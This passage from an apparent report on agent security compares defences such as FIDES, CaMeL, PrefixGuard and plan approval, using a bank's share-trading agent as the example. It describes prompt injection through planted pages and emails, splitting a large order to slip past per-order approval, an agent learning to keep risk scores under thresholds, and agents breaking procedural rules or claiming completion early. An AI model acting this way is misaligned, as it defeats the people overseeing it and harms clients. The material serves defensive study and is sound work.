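| FIDES | 21 → 0 | 65.0% → 52.5% |

The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. A bank couldn't label its fields this way, because it doesn't know in advance which ones attackers will use.

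In banking, FIDES did slightly worse than the agent that never reads tool results. Costa and colleagues attribute some of that agent's successes to guessing and to tasks where doing nothing counted as success. Many of FIDES's failures were intended, because banking tasks often tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed on average 16 per cent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks.

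Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent. They also object to the usual comparison with an unprotected agent, because it lets that agent take every action without asking. In practice, the agent would have to wait for a person's approval before each consequential action.

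They therefore count approvals. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the model the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. These results are for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| | Approvals needed in successful tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
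| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

No people took part. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed a person would have approved them. The figures therefore measure how often the agent would interrupt someone, but not how well that person would decide.

Part of PRUDENTIA's advantage comes from *endorsement*, in which a person declares a piece of data trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This saves time, but a mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval. If the desk head endorses a misleading web page, every trade the agent bases on it counts as trusted. In experiments, people have missed many bad actions even when they decided on each one separately.

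### What a trusted label leaves open

Kolluri and colleagues point out that labels can replace human approval only where its purpose is to stop attacks. Labels don't protect against a model that misreads its task, and regulators may want a person's approval for other reasons. A trade with a trusted label must therefore still satisfy the bank's dual control rule.

An action can be labelled trusted even when the agent has poor grounds for it. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent noticed a large amount, called it suspicious and changed the password. The call satisfied the policy because the agent had not read the description, which would have made the call untrusted.

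The quarantined model can also make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells it to return an empty summary. For the share agent, a planted page could make it leave the profit warning out of the risk report. The report would have an untrusted label, so the gate could hold the trade or warn the desk head. But if the model misses the warning in an announcement from a trusted source, the label stays "trusted".

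FIDES also can't guarantee that data labeled confidential stays secret. It controls the direct movement of data, but someone who watches which tools the agent calls might still infer something confidential. Preventing this completely would require enforcing a hyperproperty (a property of sets of runs, not of single runs), and Costa and colleagues consider that impractical.

### Turning a rule into a probability

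Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose judging each action by the whole path that led to it. Each policy is a function

```
π(A, P, s, Σ)  →  a number from 0 to 1
```

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path so far, *s* is the proposed action, and Σ is information shared across the organisation, such as which agents have opened which files. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy.

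The simplest policy is an approval rule, which gives 1 if the agent is about to take an external action and *P* contains no approval, and 0 otherwise. Other policies give values in between. One divides the sensitivity of the most confidential data accessed so far by the highest possible sensitivity. If the most sensitive file the share agent has opened is level 3 out of 5, an external email scores 0.6.

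The software then combines the results of all the policies:

```
v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)
```

Kaptein and colleagues call *v* the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is correct if the violations are independent. Ten policies with a score of 0.05 each give *v* = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If all ten scores depend on the same fact, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues do warn that many low scores together can block an action that no policy would block alone.

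The firm chooses thresholds for *v*. It could let actions below 0.2 run, send those between 0.2 and 0.8 to the desk head, and block the rest.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

To calibrate the scores so that about one in five actions scoring 0.2 turns out to be a violation, the firm needs many recorded runs in which people have marked the violations. According to Kaptein and colleagues, such records aren't yet available on the necessary scale. Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with, sells software based on this approach, and the software treats the scores as measures of severity instead of probabilities. The paper reports no experiments.

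Without calibration, a firm also can't use the proposed risk budget, which limits the expected number of violations across all its agents. Another weakness is that the budget counts only the score at the last step of each task. If the share agent makes a risky trade and then sends a harmless confirmation, the trade affects the budget only if the policies carry its risk forward to that step.

A threshold lacks the guarantee that a yes-or-no rule provides. If 1,000 orders each have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2, all of them run and about 100 break a policy. The decisions are also harder to explain. A client can understand that an order had no approval, but probably not why a score of 0.19 was acceptable and 0.21 was not. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent with a long memory and access to its scores might learn to keep every step below the threshold and still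 reach a forbidden result.

The bank can keep its approval rule exact within this system. If one policy gives 1, its factor in the formula is zero, so *v* is 1 whatever the others give. As long as 1 always means "block", no order runs without approval, and the graded scores can only add checks. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which the software checks hard limits before or during an action, may check soft limits afterwards, and refers some cases to a person. In a simulated purchasing task, no action broke a hard limit when the conditions were exact, as one would expect. When Besanson added errors to the checks, violations increased with the errors.

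### What PrefixGuard learned from past runs

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, do have experiments, with a monitor that learns to predict failure. Its training data are complete runs and their final results, so nobody has to mark the step that went wrong. PrefixGuard works as follows:

1. Fixed code turns each step into a record of the tool, its arguments, the result and other details.
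2. A learned component assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 kinds of event. These kinds have no names, and different tools can share one.
3. A small neural network reads the events so far and estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.
4. A separate procedure builds a finite-state machine from the same events. It merges histories into one state if they have led to failure about equally often.

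PrefixGuard's last step produces a machine whose states are learned from past results, unlike the bank's machine, where a person decides that "approved" is a state. The learned machines had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the test, and kept about 91 per cent of the neural network's accuracy on the researchers' main measure.

The researchers used records of agents working on websites, in customer service, on specialised skills and at a command line. PrefixGuard warned of 56 to 93 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark, when its threshold was set to give false alarms on about 10 per cent of successful runs. It also ranked risky moments better than every older method they tried, and far better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model used as a judge without special training.

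Suppose a similar monitor had the same success with bad orders, and the desk received 200 requests a day, two of them bad:

```
Good orders flagged:   198 × 0.10            =  19.8
Bad orders flagged:      2 × 0.56 to 0.93    =   1.1 to 1.9
```

The desk head would have about 21 orders to review instead of 200. But at the lower detection rate, even a perfect reviewer would catch only 56 per cent of the bad orders, less than the 60 per cent assumed for someone who reviews everything. At the higher rate, she would have to catch about 65 per cent of the flagged bad orders to beat that 60 per cent. The monitor is therefore useful for choosing which orders need extra care, but too unreliable for choosing which ones can skip review.

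PrefixGuard might also do worse at a bank. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on unfamiliar tasks or agents, or measure whether acting on its warnings improves results. In one example, two trained versions of the learned machine warned at the first step, but a third warned only when the run ended. More fundamentally, PrefixGuard predicts whether the agent will fail at its task. An agent that buys $90,000 of ACME in five orders has succeeded at its task, so PrefixGuard wouldn't be trained to warn about such runs unless the bank had marked them as failures.

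### Violations in runs that succeeded

Huang and colleagues also measured how often agents broke simple rules about the order of events:

| Rule | Failed runs that broke it | Successful runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: no change before looking up the details | 34.5% | 9.3% |
| Customer service: no two changes without a lookup in between | 35.3% | 6.3% |
| Command line: no claim to have finished before verification | 11.6% | 2.1% |

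These figures are rough because the rules refer to learned event types. In one run, PrefixGuard gave the same type to restarting a phone and testing whether it could send picture messages, so the test counted as a second change.

Five stricter rules, which used exact tool calls from an online shop, covered matters such as whether an order's status permitted a cancellation and where a refund could go. Of 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one of these rules, as did 19 of 94 failed runs. Some violations were attempts that the shop's software rejected, but in five of the 21 successful runs it rejected nothing. A bank that checks only whether the client got the right shares would miss equivalent violations.

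The shop's violations came from ordinary written rules, which a gate could enforce without any learning. The learned risks are more useful in combination with such rules. One state in the customer service machine had a failure risk of 13.8 per cent. The researchers formed the product of this machine and the rule about two changes, which split the state into three:

```
Rule intact, no lookup needed      9.8%
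Rule intact, lookup still needed  15.8%
Rule already broken               30.8%
```

The rule added information that the learned machine had discarded. For the share agent, adding the state of an order or the day's total could improve a learned warning in the same way, and the gate would still enforce the rules.

### Approving the plan before it runs

In plan approval, a person reviews the full series of steps before any of them runs. Suppose the agent submits this plan for client A:

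```
1     compliance_check(ACME, client A)
2–6   execute_order(buy 360 ACME at no more than $51), once a day for five days
7     confirm(client A)
```

The approval screen can show that the plan may cost up to 5 × 360 × $51 = $91,800. The desk head then decides once on that total, instead of deciding separately on five orders that each look harmless.

A finite-state machine can hold the agent to the plan the same way it enforces checks in a fixed order. The gate runs a call only if it matches the next step. CaMeL is stricter because separate software runs the program, so the model can't submit a different call. CaMeL doesn't require a person to approve the program, but a bank could add that step and use a hash to check that the program hasn't changed since approval.

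A fixed plan is a problem when conditions change. If ACME rises to $53 on the third day, the agent can stop and request approval of a new plan, which takes time. The plan could instead set an action for each price in advance, but such a plan quickly becomes hard to review, because ten yes-or-no choices can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different runs. The gate must still check the conditions in the approval record, such as the client's cash, before each order.

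Some tasks can't be planned in advance. For example, an agent told to "follow the instructions in this file" can't make a useful plan until it has read the file. Costa and colleagues found that 43.8 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks need different steps or a different answer depending on what the tools return. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL's plan can't depend on such results, while FIDES lets the model read them but then restricts it more tightly.

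### Checking a plan by machine

Software can look for missing steps before a person reviews the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL, to do this. It turns the program into a finite-state machine whose states are points in the program, and records which tools have run and where their inputs came from. A *model checker* then searches every possible path through the machine for violations of the rules.

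One of their rules requires a security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If any path through the plan lacks the approval step, the model checker returns that path, and CaMeLoT prompts the model to repair the plan. For the share agent, this would reveal a missing approval step before the agent had done hours of research. The check can show only that the plan includes a request for approval, so the gate still has to confirm that the desk head approved.

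CaMeLoT can also check that a plan includes a required later step, such as closing any incident ticket it opens. Like a gate, it can't guarantee that the step will happen, since a tool may fail, but it can reject a plan that leaves the step out. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT's automatic checks, not human approvers, on rules derived from AgentDojo and on the work of computer security teams. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, but that doesn't show how many harmful plans they catch. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the field's most important open problems.

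### The split order and the misleading report

The table shows what each method would do if the bank added it to the order machine and changed nothing else:

| | Five orders of $18,000 | A risk report without the profit warning |
|---|---|---|
| Data tracking | Runs them if they come from the client's trusted request | Can hold the trade if an untrusted page influenced the report, but not if the model overlooked a trusted source |
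| Path scoring | Holds them if a policy includes the day's total | May react to an unusual run, but has no dependable sign of the omission |
| Plan approval | Shows the desk head the total if all five are in one plan | Leaves her dependent on the report if she reads it before approving |

For the split order, the running total for each account is the best addition to the order machine. It is exact and needs no training data. Plan approval makes the total easier to judge, but can't replace it, because the agent could submit five plans with one order each. A learned score adds little here, though it might flag odd patterns that no rule covers, as MI9's drift detection is meant to do.

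The order machine handles the misleading report best when combined with data tracking, because the gate can then use labels to check that a risk report came from a source other than the trading agent. Kolluri and colleagues also suggest showing the labels and the data's origin on the approval screen, since an attacker can't alter the labels. The desk head could then notice that a favourable report relied entirely on an anonymous web page.

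If she approved the plan before any research began, the report couldn't mislead her, but she would have to decide without knowing about the profit warning. The bank could instead have her first approve a research plan that includes ACME's own announcements, and later approve the order. A state machine can block the order until the agent has opened those announcements. She would still have to read them herself, or rely on someone other than the agent, to learn whether they contain a profit warning that the report left out.
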